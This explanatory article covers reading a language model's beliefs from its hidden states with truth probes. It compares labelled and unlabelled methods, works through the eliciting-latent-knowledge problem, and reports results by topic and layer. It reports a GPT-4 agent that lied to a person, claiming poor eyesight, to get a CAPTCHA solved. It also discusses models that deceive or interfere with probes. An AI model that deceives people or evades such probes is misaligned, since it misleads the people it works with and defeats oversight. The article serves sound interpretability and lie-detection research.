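# Reading a language model's beliefs from its hidden states, with and without labelled examples

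## What it means to read a belief from a model's hidden states

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to read from these numbers whether the model treats a given statement as true. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that takes in a hidden state and outputs a number between 0 and 1, and leave the language model unchanged. Some researchers train probes on statements that people have labelled true or false. Others use no labels and search the hidden states for a pattern that has the properties truth should have.

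Language models state falsehoods fluently, sometimes even when they have the correct information. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep robots out, by claiming to be a human with poor eyesight. The agent's private notes exposed the lie, because it had written there that it should not reveal that it was a robot. If the notes had been missing or misleading, an investigator could have relied only on the model's internal state.

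### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A language model given the statement "The earth is round" first cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using that list and the lists of the tokens before it. A hidden state, or activation, is the list for one token after one layer. OPT-6.7b, the Facebook model that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

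Information in such a model flows only forward, so the hidden state at "The" cannot reflect the later word "round", while the hidden state at "round" can draw on the whole sentence. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) therefore argue that if the model works out whether the statement is true, the last token is the place to look. They also favour late layers because they guess that a model has to process grammar and word meaning before it can assess whether a claim is true.

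Marks and Tegmark checked this by swapping hidden states between prompts. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict, TRUE or FALSE. Then they reran the prompt, each time replacing one hidden state with one from a run where the sentence named Toronto instead, which makes it true. Swaps in three places pushed the verdict towards TRUE: at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the very end of the prompt. The swaps at the last word and full stop are the most informative because "Canada" and the full stop are the same in both prompts, so whatever made those swaps affect the verdict must have come from earlier in the sentence.

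### What a probe computes

The simplest probe is one line of arithmetic:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. To compute w·h, we multiply the matching entries and add up the results. We then add the number b, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the total, z, to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and fitting had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. If "Paris is in France" gives the hidden state (1.5, 0.5), the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which the sigmoid turns into p = 0.88. If "Paris is in Japan" gives (−0.5, 1), the total is −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5, and p is 0.08. The points where the total is zero form a straight line, with statements the probe calls true on one side and those it calls false on the other. The weights w form an arrow at right angles to that line. If true and false statements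 separate along the arrow, it is a truth direction. The arithmetic is the same for OPT-6.7b, but with 4,096 weights.

The probe takes only the model's hidden states as input, not the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can fit its examples by accident. Researchers therefore fit it on one set of statements, the training set, and score it on another, the test set. When Marks and Tegmark trained and tested on the same dataset, they used a random 80% for training and the rest for testing. Azaria and Mitchell used a harder test in which they held out a whole topic. For example, they scored a probe on animals after training it only on other topics, such as cities, companies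 and chemical elements.

Probes are commonly measured by accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of statements that score on the right side of a cut-off, usually 0.5. If a probe gives three true statements 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gets four of six right, or 67%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. Halving all six scores leaves the AUROC at 0.89 but puts every statement below the cut-off, so the probe calls everything false and accuracy drops to 50%.

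In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes on plain sentences and then applied them to sentences inside a chat format. The format shifted the scores, but on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the probe still ranked true sentences above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 at the layer they chose. At some earlier layers, the AUROC fell to chance. A high AUROC means that the probe orders the sentences well, but it doesn't determine where to put the cut-off between true and false.

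### Truth, common belief, internal state and output

"Paris is in France" is true, people believe it, models say it, and nobody expects a model's internals to disagree. These are four different things, but confusing them makes no difference for a sentence like this. They can differ for "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", a sentence from the study by Sturgeon and colleagues.

The statement is false, but Darwin's contemporaries would have accepted it, so whether people believe it depends on whom one asks. What the model says depends on the role it is playing. As an ordinary assistant it gives the modern view, but in character as Darwin it will assert claims of this kind. What its hidden states represent is a separate question, and answering it requires a probe.

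Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures and scaled the probe's readings so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Falsehoods believed in the figure's era scored 0.43, while claims accepted both then and now scored 0.86. The fine-tuning changed the model's output a great deal but raised the falsehoods' score by only 0.05. The model's behaviour was consistent with these readings. When the researchers challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."), it stood by 14% of the era's falsehoods and 65% of the era's truths.

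Still, 0.43 is well above 0 for falsehoods, even plausible-sounding ones. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probe may respond to coherence, or to how likely a sentence is to appear in text, as well as to anything worth calling belief, so we can't read 0.43 as 43% conviction.

A model's output can differ from what it represents internally even without role-play or intent to deceive. A model writes one token at a time and can't go back to change earlier ones. "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural way to begin a sentence, but it has few true endings, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 finished it incorrectly with "dwarf planet in our solar system". Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model may register such a sentence as false once it is complete, too late to avoid writing it. Information that a model holds internally, whether or not its output expresses it, is called latent knowledge. Asking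 the model doesn't reliably reveal it. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model asked about its beliefs produces the sort of answer its training favoured, probably without consulting its own hidden states.

Truth and common belief are harder to separate with a probe, because researchers mostly use statements on which the two agree. Marks and Tegmark say that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with their simple, uncontroversial sentences.

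### What "belief" has to mean

A model's hidden states can contain information about what is true without that information being what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an investor whose uncle is wrong about every stock. The investor can get excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's tips, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own bad forecasts. A probe may likewise extract accurate information that the model does not believe, since it is fitted to extract whatever predicts the label.

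We also need a richer notion than information to say that an internal state is mistaken. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several sciences use the word "representation", describes a person wearing prisms over their eyes who reaches left for an object on the right. Their internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, even though they get the object's location wrong.

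So Herrmann and Levinstein require an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, along with whatever else it has computed, to work out what to write. They set four standards, each a matter of degree. The tag should be accurate on subjects where we would expect the model to answer correctly. It should be coherent, so that rewording a claim doesn't change the reading and negating it flips the reading. It should be uniform, meaning that one way of decoding it works across subjects. And the model should use it. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding had earlier proposed similar conditions for linguistic features, including a separate one that the state can misrepresent. Herrmann and Levinstein think this follows from the other conditions, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it.

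An experiment can test the standard that accuracy scores miss, which is whether the model uses what a probe finds. Marks and Tegmark took false statements about Spanish words, pushed their hidden states along a candidate truth direction, and checked whether LLaMA-2-13B now labelled them TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled the false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. Logistic regression, the standard method for fitting the formula above, found a direction that scored 0.33. The direction from the average false hidden state to the average true one scored 0.85. Both directions came from the same training statements, and both kinds of probe classified the Spanish sentences about equally well. Two probes can therefore sort statements equally well even when the model relies much more on one probe's direction than on the other's.

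Belief in this sense can also change as a text goes on. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe at the first turn of a conversation and then froze it. The probe's readings in later turns moved with the answer the model kept. The result is for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, but it is a reason to treat a reading as describing the model at one point in a particular text.

Other researchers define belief without examining a model's hidden states. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of several hundred cases, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. *Stress-Testing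 LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses "default belief", meaning whatever the ordinary assistant persona says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. This definition is useful for testing lie detectors, but because it is based on output, it cannot reveal when an assistant consistently says things that its internal states represent as false.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some critics think the search for beliefs in a language model cannot succeed. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model combines word forms according to their statistics, without reference to meaning, and called it a "stochastic parrot". Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare model only predicts sequences and has no notion of truth or falsehood. He accepted that it may store knowledge, but so does an encyclopedia, and people who say that Wikipedia knows where Burundi is don't mean it literally.

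Levinstein and Herrmann answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, telling truth from falsehood could be a good way for a model to predict the next token. They also note that accurate beliefs bring no advantage in some environments, and that in others it works better to form no beliefs at all. Their reply therefore defeats the claim that models cannot have beliefs, but gives no reason to assume that they do. Experiments are needed to find out which kind of environment training provides and what training has produced in a given model.

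There is now some evidence that tracking truth helps a language model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) found that two events mentioned in the same news article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict, so a model that detects one falsehood can better predict what comes next. They then trained a tiny one-layer model on pairs of claims that were either both correct or both random. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but its hidden states began to separate true from false only after about 7,500. At about that time, it also began to assign less probability to the correct answer after a false claim. In the far larger Llama 3 8B, placing two false sentences before a statement cut the probability of the right word by a factor of about 4.5, compared with two true ones. Pushing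 the hidden states towards the "true" side raised that probability again.

In the toy model's training data, though, the "true" answer is simply the most frequent one. A model that learned from real text in this way would pick up the most common answer, even where that answer is wrong.

Researchers fit probes in two ways. In supervised elicitation, they run labelled statements through the model and adjust w and b until p is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The best-known example is Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA, though it uses a small neural network instead of the one-line formula. This training rewards the probe for matching the labels, even where the labels are wrong. In unsupervised elicitation, researchers use no truth labels and adjust the probe until its outputs meet a condition that truth would meet. For example, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) uses two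 opposite versions of a statement and trains the probe to give them probabilities that add up to 1 and are not both 0.5. Properties other than truth can also meet such a condition.

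## Deciding whether trustworthy labels can be had

Labels let researchers specify which property a probe should read. Without labels, they can only find properties that already stand out in the model, which may not include the one they want. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses a language model to label examples without human help. It searches for a set of labels that do not contradict each other and in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The researchers made pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, counted that poem as the better one, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing because it had no information about this arbitrary preference, which a handful of labelled pairs would have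 supplied.

But people can label only what they know. Wen and colleagues also used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the task was to pick the man's. Five annotators got 53.8% of the training pairs right, little better than chance, and 60% of the test pairs. A model given correct labels reached about 80%, as did ICM, which used no labels. The annotators' labels failed to bring out what the model could do. The researchers could measure these accuracies only because the bloggers had stated their own gender, which provided trustworthy labels that did not depend on anyone's judgement of the text.

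Labels also pose a problem when the aim is to read a model's beliefs, because they record the views of whoever wrote them. If a rater marks a sentence true and the model represents it as false, training on that label pushes the probe away from the model's view, whether or not the rater is right.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, posed this difficulty in a general form. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor inside the AI takes a camera's view of the vault and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted video and approve the plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. Some plans are too complicated for them to follow, and one of these might still look successful in the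 video because it replaces the diamond with a fake or makes the camera show a diamond that is no longer there.

To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent somewhere in its internal computations that the plan involves tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information by adding a reporter, a part of the network that takes in those computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truth probe is a very small reporter.

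The obvious way to train a reporter is to use scenes people can judge with confidence and hope that it also answers honestly about scenes they can't. At least two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and gives that as its answer. If a plan leaves the diamond missing but fools the viewer, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

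People label the scenes by watching the videos, so the human simulator in a sense copies the labelling process more exactly than the direct translator does. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the human simulator repeats it and so fits the labels better.

### A worked example with 1,000 statements

The same thing can happen to a probe on a language model. Suppose raters label 1,000 statements and get 50 wrong because of shared misconceptions, while the model represents all 1,000 correctly. Suppose also that one direction in the hidden states separates statements by whether the model represents them as true, and another separates them by whether people like the raters would call them true. A probe that reads the first direction (the model-view probe) matches 950 of the labels, or 95%, while a probe that reads the second (the rater-view probe) matches all 1,000.

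Training compares probes by a penalty called the loss. In logistic regression, the loss for one statement is −ln q, where q is the probability that the probe gives to the statement's label. If both probes put 0.99 on whichever answer they favour, a match costs about 0.01 and a mismatch about 4.6. The rater-view probe then has an average loss of 0.01, and the model-view probe has

(950 × 0.01 + 50 × 4.6) / 1,000 = 0.24

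The model-view probe can lower its loss by being less confident, but its average loss is still 0.20 at the best setting, which is 0.95 confidence in every answer. Training therefore moves the weights towards the raters' view.

Testing the probes on new statements won't reveal the problem if the same raters label those too. The rater-view probe will again look perfect, and the model-view probe slightly worse. Measured against the truth, the model-view probe is more accurate, and the rater-view probe is wrong on every statement where the model is right and the raters are wrong.

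The example assumes that the raters' errors follow a pattern. If the 50 wrong labels were random misclicks, no direction in the hidden states would predict them, and the model-view probe's 95% would be about the best that any probe could achieve on new statements. The example also requires the hidden states to already represent what people would say, because a single weighted sum can't simulate a person by itself.

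For a language model, that second assumption is plausible. The research group EleutherAI, in a summary also called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, points out that because human writing contains many falsehoods, the truest continuation of a text may not be the likeliest one. Keeping track of what people would write is therefore useful to a model trained to predict text. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained jointly with its predictor will almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour.

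### What changes when the labels are all correct

Researchers could drop the 50 mislabelled statements or correct their labels. Either would leave only correct labels, but the choice matters. The table shows how many labels each probe would match.

| Labels used in training | Model-view probe | Rater-view probe |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 as the raters gave them | 95% | 100% |
| Only the 950 that the raters got right | 100% | 100% |
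| All 1,000, with the 50 errors corrected | 100% | 95% |

With 950 correct labels, the two probes fit equally well, so the data no longer favour the raters' view, but they don't favour the model's either. The outcome then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to settle on one solution when several fit equally well. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, for example, leans towards whichever direction separates the statements more widely. It may also mix the two directions, and then nobody can say in advance which one the probe will follow on a new statement where they disagree. Christiano and colleagues regard this tie as the central problem, because a reporter can go wrong even when every label is correct.

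Correcting the 50 labels breaks the tie in the right direction, but it requires a more reliable source than the raters' judgement, such as a measurement, an archive or, in the blog experiment, the bloggers' own statements. A checkable fact that most people get wrong is therefore much more useful in a training set than another easy sentence about Paris.

Christiano and colleagues consider creating labels of this sort by having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. If the camera has a hundred exploitable software flaws, the operator knows which one they used, while a viewer may never think of it. A reporter that imitates the viewer would get these scenes wrong and be penalized in training, but one that imitates an extremely careful person who checks for all hundred flaws would get them right. That reporter would still miss tampering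 that relies on physics no human understands, so better labels in this case move the failure to harder questions without removing it.

They are less worried about errors in the labels and see several promising remedies. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. A second AI could point out how the rater might be wrong, so that the rater leaves doubtful items unlabelled. And if a few examples are enough to push training towards the human simulator, those examples must have an unusually large influence on the reporter, so researchers may be able to find them and relabel or discard them.

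The tolerable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If it needs 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 does no harm, because the training set will probably contain no errors. If it needs a billion, the rate would have to be about one in a billion. The 5% error rate in the worked example is far too high by this standard, but the standard is meant for a reporter flexible enough to copy any systematic error. A linear probe can copy only the errors that some direction in the hidden states predicts.

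### The worst case and the average case

Christiano and colleagues work on the worst case, which means they reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They do this because a method that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, as systems begin to outsmart people, leaving little time to find another. In the worst case, the predictor might not use human concepts, so no part of it would correspond to "diamond" or "robber". Researchers working on the average case need a method to succeed only on the models and questions they expect to meet. Their methods can therefore exploit helpful regularities that aren't guaranteed, such as truth lying along a single direction.

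Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind have applied this distinction to the choice between labelled and unlabelled methods. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), they proved that arbitrary properties can satisfy the condition that CCS imposes, and found in experiments that existing unsupervised methods pick out whatever is most prominent. In an accompanying forum post, *Discussion: Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), they explained that a method without labels had initially excited them because supervision seemed very hard. They thought people easily mix up their own knowledge, the knowledge they attribute to the model and the knowledge it really has.

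Suppose a chemist labels a statement about a compound's melting point as true because she knows the figure from a handbook. The model may have learned the same figure, learned a wrong one, or never encountered it. To label what the model believes, she would need to know which, and that is what the probe is supposed to find out.

The DeepMind authors later edited the post to say that avoiding supervision is especially important in the worst case, or in bad cases generally. In many average cases, they wrote, supervision is probably feasible and a good place to start, and they gave Azaria and Mitchell's work as an example. This seems right for plain facts, where the chemist's own belief, her guess about the model's belief and the model's actual belief will nearly always agree. Because of that agreement, success on plain facts is little evidence about cases where the three differ.

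Although they like unlabelled methods, they are not confident in them. When they polled themselves, they put more than 95% on CCS being unlikely to help directly with aligning AI, and about 70% on the same being true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. They think fully solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is somewhere between very difficult and close to impossible, but that partial solutions are possible.

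One commenter under the post doubted that a model has a view of its own, at least if it is a base model, meaning one trained only to predict human text. The commenter argued that such a model only simulates human writers. The closest thing to its own knowledge would be a sort of average human opinion, which it computes before adjusting for the particular writer. Later training to play a consistent assistant might create something more. The blog experiment is some evidence against the commenter's position, because Wen and colleagues used base models there and still extracted answers well beyond what their annotators could give. But this shows only that the models contained information the annotators lacked, which is not enough to establish that they held beliefs.

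In forum comments, Collin Burns, one of the inventors of CCS, suggested distinguishing a model's own view from its representation of human opinion by choosing questions on which people have no real opinion. A direction that tracks what people would say should then give readings near 50%, while one that tracks the model's own view can still give confident readings. Another commenter objected that people are often confident when they shouldn't be, so the direction that tracks human opinion could give confident readings too. Burns granted this but replied that researchers choose the questions.

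The proposal is attractive because it requires knowing only which questions people are undecided about, not the correct answers. But it can't identify the model's own view by itself. Researchers at DeepMind expect advanced models to represent the views of many other agents, some better informed than any human, and a confident reading might reflect one of those views instead of the model's.

A different reply to Burns questioned how much the choice between labels and no labels matters. Unsupervised methods work well mainly when the model represents truth in a simple way, and the commenter thought that supervised methods with limits on their complexity need much the same assumption. The commenter advised using whatever labels one has, but suspecting overfitting if a method performs well only with them, and saw methods without labels as useful mainly as a check. Burns broadly agreed about the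 check, but hoped to find enough unsupervised conditions to single out truth completely. Burns also gave a 75–80% chance that future models will have a usable representation of whether a statement is true, even when no human knows the answer, or that developers could easily modify them to have one.

If truth is that simple to read, a small set of correct labels may well be enough to find it. But the worked example still applies, because the model may represent what people would say just as simply.

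### What labels can do in four situations

The situations below run from the easiest to the hardest.

1. Anyone can check the facts, as with capital cities or simple sums. Labels are cheap and almost free of error, and the model very probably has the information. Researchers can use them to specify truth as the property they want, to train the probe and to test it on topics that they held out. Adding popular misconceptions, with labels from a reference work, helps to separate truth from common belief.

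2. Only experts can label the questions, as with medical diagnoses or difficult proofs. Labels are now expensive, and they may contain errors that a whole profession shares. How good they are decides whether they are worth having. When Wen and colleagues trained models to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, labels from one crowdworker per item led to 65.5% accuracy and ICM to 68.0%, measured against the majority vote of four people. They also trained two versions of a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with Anthropic's high-quality human labels and one with ICM's. The human labels produced better scores in maths and coding, where answers are clear-cut, and ICM's produced better scores in chat and safety. For a probe, it makes sense to have several experts label each item independently, to leave out the items they dispute, and to look again at any label that the fitted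 probe strongly contradicts. Where an outcome later settles the question, as a biopsy can settle a diagnosis, it makes a better label than the expert's first opinion.

3. Nobody can label the questions, for example whether an AI's plan has a flaw that no reviewer would notice. Researchers can then neither train nor test a probe on the questions they care about. They can train on easier questions and hope that the result carries over, or they can use no truth labels at all. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried both approaches on data that they could score but had made awkward in realistic ways, and found no method that performed reliably. They could see the failures because they had the answers. In real use, they warn, a method's inadequacy could stay hidden until it fails catastrophically.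 Labels on other questions are still useful for ruling methods out: a probe that fails where people can check it deserves no trust where they can't. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence, since the rater-view probe would pass it too.

4. The model has a reason to hide what it knows. People may be perfectly able to label the statements, and the labels may all be correct, but a probe trained on ordinary text learns how the model represents truth when it has nothing to hide. The model's hidden states may look different when it is deceiving someone. The most useful labels come from cases where a model lies about facts that people have checked, and researchers can create these by training a model to lie. A model that has learned to deceive by itself might do so differently, and it might also interfere with the attempt to read it. Canavan and colleagues left such interference out of their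 tests, so even their discouraging results come from models that were not trying to resist.

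## Training a truth probe on labelled statements

If anyone can check the facts, researchers can trust the labels on the statements they use to train a truth probe. The best-known procedure is SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023 and other researchers still use as a baseline. To repeat it, researchers have to choose the statements, the hidden state to read, the classifier, the test method, and the cut-off between true and false.

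### Writing the statements

Azaria and Mitchell needed clearly true and clearly false statements on several unrelated topics, about facts that were probably in the language model's training data. They found no such dataset, so they made one with 6,084 statements: 1,458 about cities, 1,200 about companies, 1,008 about animals, 930 about chemical elements, 876 about inventions and 612 scientific facts.

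For every topic except scientific facts, they started from a table in a reliable source, such as a periodic table for the elements or a Forbes list for the companies. Hydrogen's row gives its atomic number as 1, which yields the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false statement, they took the value from another row chosen at random, which gave "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If that row had the same value, they picked another row.

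Swapping gives the true and false statements the same wording and much the same vocabulary, so a probe gains little from sentence length or rare words. But common answers still appear more often in true statements than in false ones. Suppose 40 of 100 companies in a table have their headquarters in the United States. The true statements then name the United States 40 times. The false statements about those 40 companies never name it, because of the redrawing rule, and the false statements about the other 60 name it about 24 times. A probe that called every statement naming the United States true would be right about 62% of the time on those statements, without any information about the companies.

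Random swaps also produce some very easy falsehoods. For example, one statement in the dataset is that the whale has a long snout, large ears and a diet of termites. Drawing the false value from a similar row, such as a neighbouring country or a related animal, would make the training set harder.

The scientific facts are the only statements that weren't derived from a table. ChatGPT supplied well-known facts and then the opposite of each. Two people checked these statements, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped the 48 that either person questioned.

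### Choosing the token and the layer

The next step is to run each statement through the language model separately and save the hidden state of the statement's last token. Azaria and Mitchell did this with OPT-6.7b and Meta's Llama 2-7b, both of which have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. They expected the last layer to represent mainly information about the next token, and the early layers to represent simpler features of the text. They couldn't tell in advance which layer would be best, so they fitted a separate probe to each of layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32.

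The last token is a reasonable place to read the hidden state of a short sentence, but it matters whether that token is a word or a full stop. Marks and Tegmark read the hidden state at the full stop. When they read it at the last word instead, the largest differences between hidden states sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

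In a longer answer, the mistake may come well before the end. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares SAPLMA with methods that pool over all the tokens of an answer, using three models and four sets of questions. Max-pooling had a higher AUROC than SAPLMA in 11 of the 12 combinations, for example 0.92 against 0.87 on trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B.

There are at least two other ways to choose the layer. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) describes trying several layers and keeping the one that does best on a validation set, a set of labelled examples used for neither training nor testing. Marks and Tegmark chose layer 15 for LLaMA-2-13B, using their experiment that swapped hidden states between prompts to find where the model's verdict depended on the statement. Swapping takes more work, but it selects a layer for its effect on the model's output.

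### The classifier and its simpler rivals

The simplest probe computes one weighted sum of the hidden state and applies the sigmoid function. SAPLMA adds three steps before this. The first computes 256 weighted sums of the hidden state's 4,096 numbers and replaces negative results with zero. The second does the same with 128 weighted sums of those 256 results, and the third with 64 weighted sums of those 128. A final weighted sum and a sigmoid turn the 64 numbers into a probability. Replacing negative results with zero allows the boundary between true and false to bend, because otherwise all four steps would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

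This network has about 1.09 million adjustable numbers, while logistic regression has 4,097. Azaria and Mitchell trained the network for five epochs (passes through the training statements) using Adam, a standard optimisation method. They did not tune any of these settings.

Adding layers to a probe may not make it more accurate. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe on true and false statements with a random 80/20 split. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary with the widest margin, were the most accurate. Probes with several layers did worse, and the difference of means was reasonably accurate.

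The difference of means requires no step-by-step fitting at all. We average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe's output is then sigmoid(θ·h). The direction θ doesn't depend on how the statements vary within each group, so it can differ from the direction logistic regression finds.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. Truth adds (2, 0), and falsehood subtracts it. A second property, such as being about a large city, adds (1, 1) if present and subtracts it if absent. The true statements then lie at (3, 1) and (1, −1), and the false ones at (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). The averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so their difference is (4, 0), which points exactly in the truth direction.

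Logistic regression, trained for long enough, converges to the direction (1, −1) instead. The effect of city size cancels out along this direction, so both true statements score 2 and both false ones score −2. In the space of hidden states, the nearest true and false statements are about 2.8 apart along this direction, compared with 2 along the difference of means. Logistic regression therefore separates statements of this kind more widely, but its direction is 45 degrees from the truth direction.

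Marks and Tegmark correct the difference of means when the new statements resemble the training statements. The output becomes sigmoid(θ·Σ⁻¹h), where the matrix Σ describes how hidden states vary around their own group's average. In the example, with a little random noise added, the correction rotates the boundary almost to where logistic regression puts it. They omit the correction for unfamiliar statements, since the pattern of variation may be different.

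*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) compares logistic regression with the difference of means across many datasets. Logistic regression did better on data from the same source as the training data or a related one, while the difference of means did slightly better on new kinds of task. The difference of means also had a much larger effect on LLaMA-2-13B's verdicts in the experiment on Spanish words, so it is a good first choice for studying how the model represents truth. Logistic regression is a better first choice for sorting sentences like those it was trained on. These comparisons give no reason to prefer SAPLMA's larger network for either purpose.

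### What holding out a topic tests

Azaria and Mitchell held out each of the six topics in turn. Holding out cities, for example, left 4,626 statements for training. Each time, they trained three probes from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

Holding out a whole topic is a better test than a random split, because a probe can do well on a random split by learning facts about the topic. If it is trained on several statements about hydrogen, it may learn what goes with hydrogen. When the training data leaves out the chemical elements, the probe has to rely on something that statements about them share with statements about other topics.

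However, statements about cities and companies both name countries, so a tendency to label statements that mention the "United States" as true could carry over from one topic to the other. The OPT probe scored highest on these two topics. A control experiment suggests that such cues explain little of the result. Azaria and Mitchell trained the same kind of network on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, which would also reflect the names of countries. This network reached only 54% on cities and 55% on companies.

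Testing on a held-out topic barely shows whether the probe works on other sentence forms. Most of the statements, in both the training and test topics, are short, affirmative sentences built on templates. A probe could therefore do well on the held-out topic and still fail on questions, longer passages or, as Levinstein and Herrmann later found, statements containing "not". Scientific facts are a partial exception because they vary more in form, and the probe did about as well on them as on the average topic.

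### Accuracy by topic and layer

The table gives the percentage of statements that the best layer's probe classified correctly on each held-out topic, where guessing would give about 50%. The last column gives results for the strongest prompting method that Azaria and Mitchell tried with OPT. It compares the probability OPT assigns to a statement after "It is true that" with the probability after "It is false that".

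| Held-out topic | OPT-6.7b probe, layer 20 | Llama 2-7b probe, layer 16 | "It is true that", OPT-6.7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.3 | 92.2 | 52.3 |
| Inventions | 72.7 | 89.4 | 50.7 |
| Chemical elements | 62.0 | 69.4 | 56.9 |
| Animals | 60.6 | 77.7 | 48.5 |
| Companies | 81.2 | 86.6 | 68.8 |
| Scientific facts | 68.2 | 82.5 | 58.4 |
| Average | 71.0 | 83.0 | 55.9 |

Asking OPT-6.7b directly whether a statement was true never gave more than 52% accuracy. Showing it three or five labelled examples first gave an average of 54%, even though the examples came from the topic under test. The probe therefore extracted information that none of these prompts did. But OPT-6.7b was small and had little ability to follow instructions, and Azaria and Mitchell did not report prompting results for Llama 2-7b, so we can't tell from their experiment how close a good prompt would have come to the probe's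 83% accuracy.

They suggest that the probes did worse on elements and animals because the models' training data contained less about these topics. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The templates could also have contributed, since they produced some awkward sentences about animals, such as "The llama has a diet of herbivore".

The averages of 71% and 83% are the best of five layers, chosen after seeing the test results:

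| Layer | OPT-6.7b average | Llama 2-7b average |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2 | 83.0 |
| 20 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| 24 | 68.9 | 76.2 |
| 28 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| 32 (last) | 64.5 | 71.1 |

A layer picked at random from these would score about 67% on average with OPT and 77% with Llama. Choosing the best score after testing usually overstates how well a method will do on new data, because that score may be partly due to chance. The overstatement is probably small here, because layer 20 is still the best for OPT and layer 16 for Llama when any one topic is left out of the average. But the best layer differs between the two models, so a new model needs its own search, which requires labels.

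### The shuffled-label check

A probe with over a million parameters might memorise about 5,000 training statements. To check this, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels so that they no longer depended on the statements, then trained the probe again. OPT's layer-20 probe fitted 86.4% of its training data on average with the real labels, but only 62.5% with the shuffled ones.

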